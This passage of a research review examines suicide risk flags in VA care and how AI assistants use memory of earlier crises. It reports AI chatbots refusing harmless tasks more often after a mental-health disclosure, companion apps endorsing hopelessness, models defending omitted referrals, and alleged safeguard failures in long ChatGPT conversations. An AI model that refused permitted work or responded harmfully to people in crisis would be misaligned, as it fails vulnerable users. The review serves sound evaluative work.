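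This partly answers the most serious English objection, that patients rated low risk get turned away. But a programme that phones only the top 0.1% is still using a score to decide who gets a service, and staff cannot spend the hours those calls take on anyone else. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for this purpose, which also counts against the list. Since nobody has shown that the calls prevent deaths, VA has to justify them by the extra appointments and safety plans, and by a reduction in attempts that may not be real.

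The two systems also face different problems. It is realistic to give full care to everyone who has already harmed themselves, the group NICE is writing about, but not to all of VHA's patients. For a patient who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, the English guidance and VA's emergency department policy recommend much the same thing, a safety plan made with a clinician, so the dispute is about patients who have not recently done either.

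VHA could test its side of that dispute more directly by extending the list to the top 0.2% at each facility for a few years and randomly choosing which of the added veterans get a call. Deaths would still be too few to compare, but attempts are common enough in this group for a trial to show whether the calls reduce them.

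## What does being flagged do to the person?

When Ross and colleagues calculated how accurate a flag must be, they left out the distress and lost trust that a false alarm can cause. Few figures were available for them to include. A flag could harm someone in four ways. Staff might treat the person differently, put physical complaints down to mental illness, or force treatment on them, and the person might hide suicidal thoughts in future. Nobody seems to have measured the first two harms for suicide flags, and the evidence on the other two is indirect. Researchers have more often asked patients what they think of flagging, and most of those asked approve.

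### What patients think of being flagged

For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 62 patients at three US health systems. One system had no risk model yet, so its patients answered hypothetical questions. At the second, a flag prompted clinicians in one mental health clinic to ask the 5% of patients at highest predicted risk about suicidal thoughts. At the third, case managers phoned the top 2.5%.

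Of the 62 patients, 42 liked the idea of such models, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. Many thought that predicting suicide from medical records was no different from predicting heart disease. One, who had tried to buy life insurance, feared that companies would use the predictions to refuse people services. Thirteen worried that contacting someone about suicide could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and 13 worried that a flag could lead to forced treatment or legal trouble. One person raised both worries, so 25 of the 62 raised at least one.

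Most of the patients didn't know a model had flagged them, because their clinicians asked about suicide without mentioning the model. Their interviews are therefore evidence of how people react to the question, but reveal little about how they react to being flagged. Very few had felt anxious, and none of the 40 patients at these two systems said the conversation had damaged their relationship with the clinician or case manager. That is reassuring, but with only 40 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. On a list the size of REACH VET's, 7% would be about 440 people a month, compared with the three or four who die.

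VA is more open about its model. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* describes advice that clinicians tell veterans the model has identified them unless there is a reason not to. VA's Matthew Miller told MDedge that some veterans thank the caller and want to talk, while others answer "Leave me alone!", but he gave no figures for either reaction. Yarborough and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 102 psychiatric inpatients read three versions of such a conversation and rarely objected to any. However, these patients were imagining the call.

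Veterans also accept routine questions about suicide. In *Veteran Perspectives on Population-Based Suicide Risk Screening in VHA Primary Care* (2023), more than 90% of 868 screened veterans thought it appropriate for primary care staff to ask, and about half wanted to be asked at every visit. Fewer than half of those invited answered the survey, and veterans who resented the question may have been less likely to respond.

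### Who should make contact, and how

Patients interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues strongly preferred to hear about their risk from a therapist they already knew. A minority would accept hearing it from a primary care doctor they knew well. Above all, they wanted someone trained to talk about suicide, and some described clinicians who clearly lacked that training.

Many liked the idea of having the conversation during a visit, where each person can see the other's reactions. But some pointed out that waiting for a patient at risk to book an appointment could be dangerous, and 50 of the 62 found it acceptable for staff to make contact first. Some preferred an email because it would give them time to think before answering. Patients suggested phoning anyone who doesn't come in, then emailing, then sending a letter that invites the person to get in touch.

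A method that patients find acceptable may still not work. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues invited patients to two programmes by online message, much as some of these patients wanted, but neither programme reduced self-harm.

Yarborough and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 1,357 health plan members, who wanted only trusted clinicians to see the results of a risk model. Far more people can see a chart flag, and *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) explains that VA staff may place one only if the risk outweighs the loss of privacy.

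### Does asking about suicide make things worse?

There is little evidence that asking someone about suicide puts the idea into their head. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which researchers asked people about suicide or showed them material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. Adolescents' suicidal thoughts fell by nearly twice as much as adults'.

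The fall in suicidal thoughts could be partly regression to the mean, because it was measured in the same people before and after. *What's the harm in asking?* avoids this problem by pooling eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, but calls for more good randomised trials. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

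These results support asking a flagged patient about suicidal thoughts, but they don't cover telling a patient that a computer has put them in the top 0.1% for suicide risk. Being told that is different from being asked a question, especially for someone who was feeling well.

### How staff treat someone with a label

The closest evidence on how staff treat people flagged for suicide risk concerns other labels. A behavioural flag warns staff that a patient has been threatening or disruptive, and VA displays it through the same system as its suicide flag. In *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) found that 683 of 195,691 emergency patients had such a flag. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 among Black patients and 2.4 among White patients.

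Differences in behaviour might explain some of that gap, but two studies of children make it less likely that they explain all of it. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* found that staff at a paediatric emergency department marked Black youths as a high aggression risk more often than White youths, even when their recorded screening answers were similar. In *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) found higher flag rates for Black children across 55,865 hospital encounters, particularly among those under eight. They suggest staff may have been reacting to the families as well as the children.

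Clinicians' notes show a similar pattern. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes for words such as "resistant" and "noncompliant". After adjustment for health and social characteristics, the odds of having at least one such word in their notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that such words can spread because clinicians copy old notes into new ones.

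None of this is evidence about suicide flags. A behavioural flag warns staff that the patient may be a danger to them, so it could make them wary, while a suicide flag might make them kinder. The studies also show more about who gets a label than about how it affects care. But clinicians also rely on judgement when they place a suicide flag, so race could affect that decision too. In this case, Black patients might be flagged less often because staff fail to recognise that they are suicidal.

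VHA could measure how flagging affects care with data it already holds. Patients just above and just below REACH VET's cut-off have nearly the same predicted risk, so researchers could compare the two groups' waiting times, pain relief and the wording of their later notes. Chart flags would be harder to study, because patients who get one are usually in a worse state than those who don't.

### Physical complaints put down to mental illness

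Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when a clinician attributes the symptoms of one illness to another the patient is already known to have. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022) reviewed 25 publications on the problem and concluded that it probably contributes to the higher death rate among people with mental illness.

In interviews for *Although I'm mentally ill*, patients said that staff took their physical symptoms less seriously after learning of a psychiatric diagnosis. *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions*, a systematic review, cites research in which patients with psychiatric diagnoses got fewer pain assessments than other patients. Family doctors interviewed for *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care* partly blamed this problem on short appointments, since it takes time to work out whether a symptom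 comes from the mental illness, a drug or something else. Some had referred patients to specialists for a physical problem and then had to explain that the referral was not about mental illness.

These studies are about psychiatric diagnoses rather than suicide flags. Many people with a flag already have a diagnosis, so the flag may make little difference to them. The risk could be greater for the cancer patients whom REACH VET identifies even though they have never seen mental health staff. A suicide flag might be the first psychiatric label in their records, when they need clinicians to take their pain and tiredness seriously. An assistant that remembers a crisis could similarly fail to take a later question about tiredness seriously.

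Dent and colleagues found no significant change in deaths from any cause under REACH VET. This result is weak evidence against a large effect on physical care, because untreated pain doesn't appear in death records and an undiagnosed illness can take more than two years to kill someone.

### Forced treatment

Some of the patients who told Yarborough and colleagues they feared coercion had already been in a psychiatric hospital against their will or had police come to their home. One said that being identified would "strike fear in me".

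VA's programme should carry less of this risk than a flag that feeds directly into admission decisions. Its follow-up is meant to be voluntary, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). The fall in psychiatric admissions that McCarthy and colleagues estimated is also some evidence against widespread coercion. But that estimate is uncertain, and involuntary admissions could have risen if voluntary ones fell by more. Yarborough and colleagues recommend that future research measure psychiatric admissions after a health system introduces a model. Counting involuntary admissions separately would answer the patients' question much better.

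### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Many people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, whether or not they have ever been flagged. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed Australians aged 16 to 25 who had recently had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, compared 6,770 people in 12 countries who had ever had such thoughts. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist explained why in their own words.

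| People surveyed | Had hidden suicidal thoughts | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 37% to 38% | Embarrassment |
| Young Australians | 39% | Doubt that it would stay confidential |
| Adults in 12 countries | 7% (Taiwan) to 48% (US) | "Negative internal experiences" |
| 66 therapy clients | All, by design | Practical consequences outside therapy |

Fear of involuntary admission is strongest in the last group. Seventy percent of these clients feared practical consequences, chiefly admission, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. Some thought that even mild suicidal thoughts would put them in hospital, which is usually wrong. The sample was small, and Blanchard notes in the doctoral thesis behind the study that it had too few men and members of minorities.

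Fear of admission looks less dominant in the larger surveys. In the 12-country study, the most common type of reason concerned people's own feelings, and only 36% of those who had hidden their thoughts gave it. In the US surveys, people cited embarrassment for more than 70% of the things they had hidden, and not wanting the information in their medical record for more than half. Levy and colleagues pooled these reasons across suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault, so the percentages for suicidal thoughts alone could differ. Fear of admission is a major reason, and perhaps the main one for some American therapy clients, but removing it would still leave embarrassment and worry about records.

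The label itself discourages some people from speaking up. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* describes focus groups in which people aged 16 to 25 named loss of privacy and terms such as "risk" as reasons for keeping quiet.

*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of telling a clinic they had no thoughts of self-harm. Many said the answer had been true when they gave it. Others said they had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control of what happened to them. One would have welcomed something like a flag and suggested that staff call quickly when a patient with several past attempts sends worrying emails.

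### Does a flag lead to more hiding?

The closest evidence comes from *Past Levels of Mental Health Intervention and Current Nondisclosure of Suicide Risk*, a study of men over 50. Men who had been in a psychiatric hospital were more likely to conceal current suicide risk, while men whose only treatment for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was outpatient therapy were more likely to report it fully. Bad experiences in hospital could explain this difference, but so could the severity of the men's illness, and the researchers could not establish the cause.

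In the Australian survey, by contrast, 59% of the young people who had told their clinician about suicidal thoughts had attempted suicide at some time, compared with 28% of those who had not. A past crisis evidently doesn't stop everyone from telling a clinician. But those who had told also reported more suicide-related stigma, averaging 53 against 47 on a scale from 16 to 80. Telling a clinician may have exposed them to stigma, or they may already have experienced more of it because more of them had attempted suicide.

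A proper test would have to follow the same patients before and after a flag and separate concealment from recovery, because both show up in the record as fewer reports of suicidal thoughts. Researchers could ask patients twice, once through their clinician and once through someone with no power over their care. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent*, 10.4% of outpatients disclosed suicidal intent to research assistants and 5.6% to clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. If the gap between the two answers widened after a flag, but not among similar patients without one, flagging would probably be leading people to hide suicidal thoughts.

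Some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they don't know what will happen if they speak up, and clinicians can reduce that uncertainty by explaining it. A student interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because the student was living in another state and didn't know its reporting laws. Clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, who treat people with military ties, tell clients in advance what would lead them to recommend admission and promise that it won't come as a surprise. Veterans interviewed for *Trust is the basis for effective suicide risk screening* (2013) said they were more honest with clinicians who showed empathy and explained why they were asking.

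## What do AI assistants now do with a crisis disclosed in an earlier conversation?

Some people who hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician tell a chatbot about them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that share to ChatGPT's stated user count of 900 million and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. Many presumably return later to ask about something else.

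### ChatGPT's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use safety notes from earlier chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes, called safety summaries, about anything in a conversation that might matter in a later high-risk situation. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond in such cases by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or steering the user towards something safer.

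Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation is relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the resulting rules. It says the company keeps notes for "a limited time" without giving a number of days, and it doesn't explain what triggers a note or whether users can read, correct or delete one.

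According to OpenAI, ChatGPT still uses context from earlier conversations for safety when memory is off, and it can do so in temporary chats too, which people may choose because they want a fresh start. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised answer, but the list may be incomplete. A user who gets an oddly cautious answer about insomnia therefore can't be sure whether an old crisis was the reason.

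The undisclosed trigger matters because the base rate is so low. Suppose a detector correctly flagged 90% of the 1.35 million people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million wrongly, a PPV of 12%. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the others. These accuracy figures are hypothetical, but OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2025, when it wrote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. Safety summaries have a second filter, since ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when a later request makes it relevant. OpenAI has not published an error rate for either step.

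### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the update on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. The table shows the improvements OpenAI reported.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after. If its figures are relative increases in the share of safe replies, the old rate in the suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations was at most 72%, because a 39% rise from anything higher would exceed 100%. At least 28% of the old replies in those tests therefore fell short, as did at least a third within long conversations. The figures set no minimum for the new rate, because a rise from 20% to 28% is also an improvement of about 39%.

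OpenAI chose hard cases, so failures should be much rarer in everyday use. It retrained ChatGPT to use context more carefully at the same time as it added the notes, and the published results don't separate the effects of the two changes. The cross-conversation figures come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra.

In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with safety summaries and replies written without them. That is reassuring for most people. But people who have had a crisis and are now asking about something unrelated are the most likely to notice a difference, and OpenAI doesn't report their preferences separately.

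### When the note is wrong

OpenAI also had the notes themselves scored, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

Very different sets of notes can have an average score of 4.34. If the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, two thirds of the notes could have scored 4 and the rest 5, so that most had a small error. Or five in six could have been perfect and one in six scored 1, which would be much worse for users.

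Even a small error can matter in a note about a crisis. If a user writes that her sister wanted to die last year, and the note records that the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the note describes the wrong person. A note could also record a passing thought as a plan, leave out a plan the user mentioned, or present a scene from a novel as a confession. Some of these errors would make ChatGPT too cautious, and others would make it miss a real danger.

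A note can also match the conversation and still mislead, for example if two people share an account. Checking notes against chat logs won't reveal that error, and the user could spot it only if OpenAI showed them the note.

### Claude's memory and crisis banner

By default, Anthropic's Claude keeps health out of its memory, so a crisis that someone describes in one chat should not be saved there. If the user later chooses to include sensitive topics, Claude doesn't go back and save what it missed, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the Anthropic piece to 25 August 2026.

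According to Anthropic, the first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on the setting that allows such memories. The notice could appear just after someone has described a crisis, which is a bad time to decide whether to keep a lasting record. Deleting the chat doesn't delete a memory that came from it, but the user can delete the memory from a list.

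With the default settings, an old crisis is less likely to affect an unrelated answer in Claude than in ChatGPT, but Claude may also miss that a harmless-looking question follows a disclosure from the week before. Claude's search of past chats could sometimes find that disclosure, but Anthropic presents the search as a way to resume earlier work, not as a safety check.

Claude's main crisis feature works within the current conversation. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system can show a banner with helplines and a link to a safety plan. The detector is deliberately broad. According to Anthropic, it also responds to fiction about suicide and to people who want to help somebody else. Such a low threshold is reasonable because users can dismiss the banner, and it neither affects their account nor sends anything to the helpline.

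After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. This should limit the kind of fatigue that clinicians develop with repeated alerts. But if a user's state worsens during those two hours, the user will see a helpline only if Claude's own reply mentions one.

The safety plan comes from Koko, a nonprofit, and people complete it alone and anonymously in about five minutes. In the trials where safety planning reduced suicidal behaviour, a clinician made the plan with the patient and phoned afterwards. Koko's version might also help, but those trials don't show that it does.

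Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March 2026 and found its crisis features strong. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and it held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This was a fair test of memory within a chat, but it did not test memory between chats.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes and quantifies the same pattern.

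The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things a good reply should do, with a weight for each. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its final reply earns. The median score among 25 models was 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%, largely because it often failed to detect the crisis.

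| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Point to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The models were better at avoiding harm than at giving help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some way to reach a person. If the sample is typical, the models offered no way to reach a person at any point in about 2% of the conversations they recognised as crises, and the final reply offered none in about 6%.

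The models also did no better as the danger grew. They scored an average of 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm, and within two points of that at every other stage. One model's content filter seemed poorly targeted, returning an empty reply to 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but to only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

Muse Spark's lead may be partly due to the length of its replies. Its typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion. After a simple adjustment for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. It is also unclear whether a person in crisis would read a reply that long. Since the test, Meta has released a newer family of models, Muse Wonder.

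When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, the models usually preferred their own, even when the lengths were similar, so inability doesn't seem to be the main reason for the omissions. When the missing item was a source of help, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. Some of those defences could be right, since clinicians also disagree about what makes a good reply.

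### Companion apps and older models

Rein and colleagues tested models through a developer interface, without the settings and characters that a finished product adds. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products instead. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, had a language model play six people in crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each conversation had 20 turns, and the simulated person either had suicidal thoughts or was already planning suicide. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

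| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

On Character.AI, where users can create characters, "Therapist" did no better than "Bully Cheerleader" on the measure in the last column. When the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, Replika's harmful behaviours rose from 6 to 18 per conversation, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half their conversations.

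Recognising a crisis was a poor predictor of safe behaviour. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, but it behaved harmfully five or more times in almost as many conversations. An assistant that remembered a user's crisis perfectly could fail in the same way.

The simulated users spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including its colloquial English, so the rates could differ elsewhere. The researchers did the work between May and July 2026. Since then, Google has released Gemini 4, and Anthropic's strongest public model is now Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between companion apps and general assistants is large enough that it probably persists after one round of updates, but the individual figures may already be out of date.

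*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) covers five even older, mostly small models, all from 2024 or 2025: Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini. They answered 2,044 single messages from public datasets. Overall, only 0.26% to 2.79% of their replies were harmful, but 60% of the messages showed no crisis. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, while GPT-5 nano's rate was below 1.2% in every category.

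The most useful finding for crisis memory is that all five models did worse when a message asked for information without saying why the person wanted it. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports something similar from 300 longer role plays that the company Mpathic ran with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since surpassed by newer models. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Safety summaries are meant for these indirect questions, where an earlier disclosure can supply the missing reason.

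None of these independent tests checks whether they work, because each test conversation stands alone. Of the figures here, only OpenAI's own cover a disclosure in one chat and a question in another. Outside researchers could run such a test on the public product, but they would need a new account for each simulated person, because one person's crisis could otherwise affect the replies to the next.

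### Months of disclosures

Two deaths in early 2025 show what ChatGPT did with repeated disclosures before OpenAI introduced safety summaries.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint in Raine v. OpenAI, they allege that the company's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, and that the number rose from two or three a week to more than 20 a week, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing safeguards.

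The flags and the referrals could both be real, because a system that scores each message separately can suggest a helpline a hundred times without anyone noticing that the messages are becoming more frequent. If the complaint's figures are right, a simple weekly count would have shown the increase.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the parents sued, described the company's practice at the time. OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected a plan to harm other people. For self-harm, it relied on supportive replies, referrals to helplines and blocking unsafe answers, and it did not contact the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first and give an unsafe answer many messages later. It said it was researching how to make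 ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. The safety summaries followed nine months later.

More human review would be hard to provide. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. OpenAI has since added alerts for parents and Trusted Contact, which can notify someone an adult user has chosen. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, partly because the parent alerts failed in its tests.

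Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, learned of the chats only months after the death, when the friend searched Rottenberg's laptop. Reiley has shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

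ChatGPT recognised the danger and recommended the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted the line. In a test like DistressBench, a reply that names the right crisis line can earn much of the credit for directing someone to help. But Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person.

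Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. We can't tell from the log whether she is right, because many people hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists without ever using a chatbot. But her daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts for months without telling her therapist.

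## When should a remembered crisis change an assistant's answer?

An assistant that remembers a user's suicidal crisis can err by ignoring it when it changes what a later question probably means. It can also err by bringing the crisis up, or becoming guarded, when the user wants help with something unrelated.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to the first error. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money, and another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. When the rating model had no information about the user, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). When it had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). A gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user, so an assistant may have information about a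 vulnerability and still give an answer that ignores it. The size of the drop depends on one rating model whose scores no clinician checked, and the study did not focus on suicide.

The second error is easy to provoke. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question and a list of memories, some of them irrelevant to the question. In the typical model, an irrelevant memory distorted the answer in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. GPT-5.2 made this error least often, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on questions that required a memory, so ignoring irrelevant memories and using relevant ones well seem to be partly separate skills.

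Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another thought a week was long enough for an assistant to remember a bad mood. But users also complained when an assistant forgot things they had deliberately told it.

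Memory can also make an assistant underestimate risk if it assumes that a user who was safe in March is still safe in June. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, includes cases where an assistant recalls its own earlier reassurance and uses it to play down new symptoms.

### Advice that comes too early, too late or not at all

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied what an assistant with memory does after a crisis. They simulated the users to avoid putting anyone at risk. They started with at least six months of chat history from each of 22 volunteers and built 72 simulated users from each history by varying the users' tone and knowledge of health. Each of these 1,584 users had 60 chats with Google's Gemma 4 31B, which kept dated facts about the user and summaries of recent chats.

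In two of the three versions, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The user never mentioned it again in one version and came back to it one to three times in the other. The third version, a control, had no crisis. With three kinds of crisis, that made 14,256 simulations.

The researchers judged the timing of advice by the user's state, which could be acute, settling, open to next steps or rebuilding. The user moved up one state after two messages that showed progress, and any new crisis returned them to acute. Advice was premature if the user wasn't ready for it, such as recommending a course of therapy to someone still in immediate danger. It lagged if the user was ready for more, such as suggesting a walk to someone who was ready to look for a counsellor. Advice the user had asked for was never premature. An omission meant leaving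 out something the study's clinicians considered critical to safety in that state, such as naming a specific source of help during an acute crisis.

| | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature advice, user never returned to the crisis | 20.4% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Lagging advice, user never returned to it | 25.9% | 19.0% | 41.6% |
| Lagging advice, user returned to it | 20.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
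| Sessions with an omission, user never returned to it | 59.3% | 61.4% | 82.7% |
| Sessions with an omission, user returned to it | 30.8% | 38.3% | 66.8% |

Across the three kinds of crisis, premature advice fell from 20.8% to 14.9% when the user returned to the subject. Omissions also fell. Lagging advice, which was counted only when the user was ready for next steps, fell too, but that drop could have been due to chance. The assistant could draw on its memory in both versions, so the improvement probably came from what the user said.

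The crisis itself made the timing of advice worse. Outside the acute moments, 7.4% of the advice in chats about the crisis was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches of the same simulation. Premature advice was most common when users came back to the crisis upset and then withdrew, at 18.4%, compared with 10.1% when they came back ready to plan a next step. The assistant also gave advice less often to users who wrote in an upset tone, in 65% of its replies, compared with 69% to 73% for users who wrote in other tones.

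The assistant did something clearly unhelpful in 1.8% of sessions, and in 68.9% it did at least one thing the clinicians recommended. It most often left out following up with the user and planning next steps. Testing only for harmful replies would miss these omissions.

These results come from one assistant model talking to simulated people. A language model did the labelling, and human checkers agreed with its labels for the kind of advice and the user's progress only about 70% of the time. More importantly for crisis memory, every simulation used an assistant with memory, so the study does not show whether the assistant would have done better or worse without it.

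### What a bare label does

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how models respond when told only that a user has a mental health condition. Eight models attempted 176 multi-step tasks that required software tools, each with a harmful and a harmless version. Some prompts had no personal details, some began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. The table shows how often six of the models refused.

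| | Harmless: no biography | Biography | With disclosure | Harmful: no biography | Biography | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
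| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

The other two, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini, changed by little more than a point on harmless tasks.

More than half of Opus 4.5's extra refusals of harmless tasks appeared with the biography alone. Adding the mental health disclosure raised refusals by another eight points, but neither that increase nor any other model's was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Yildirim also tested sentences about a physical disability and a chronic illness on three of the models, and these did not consistently have the same effect. This is weak evidence that the mention of mental health in particular made these models more cautious.

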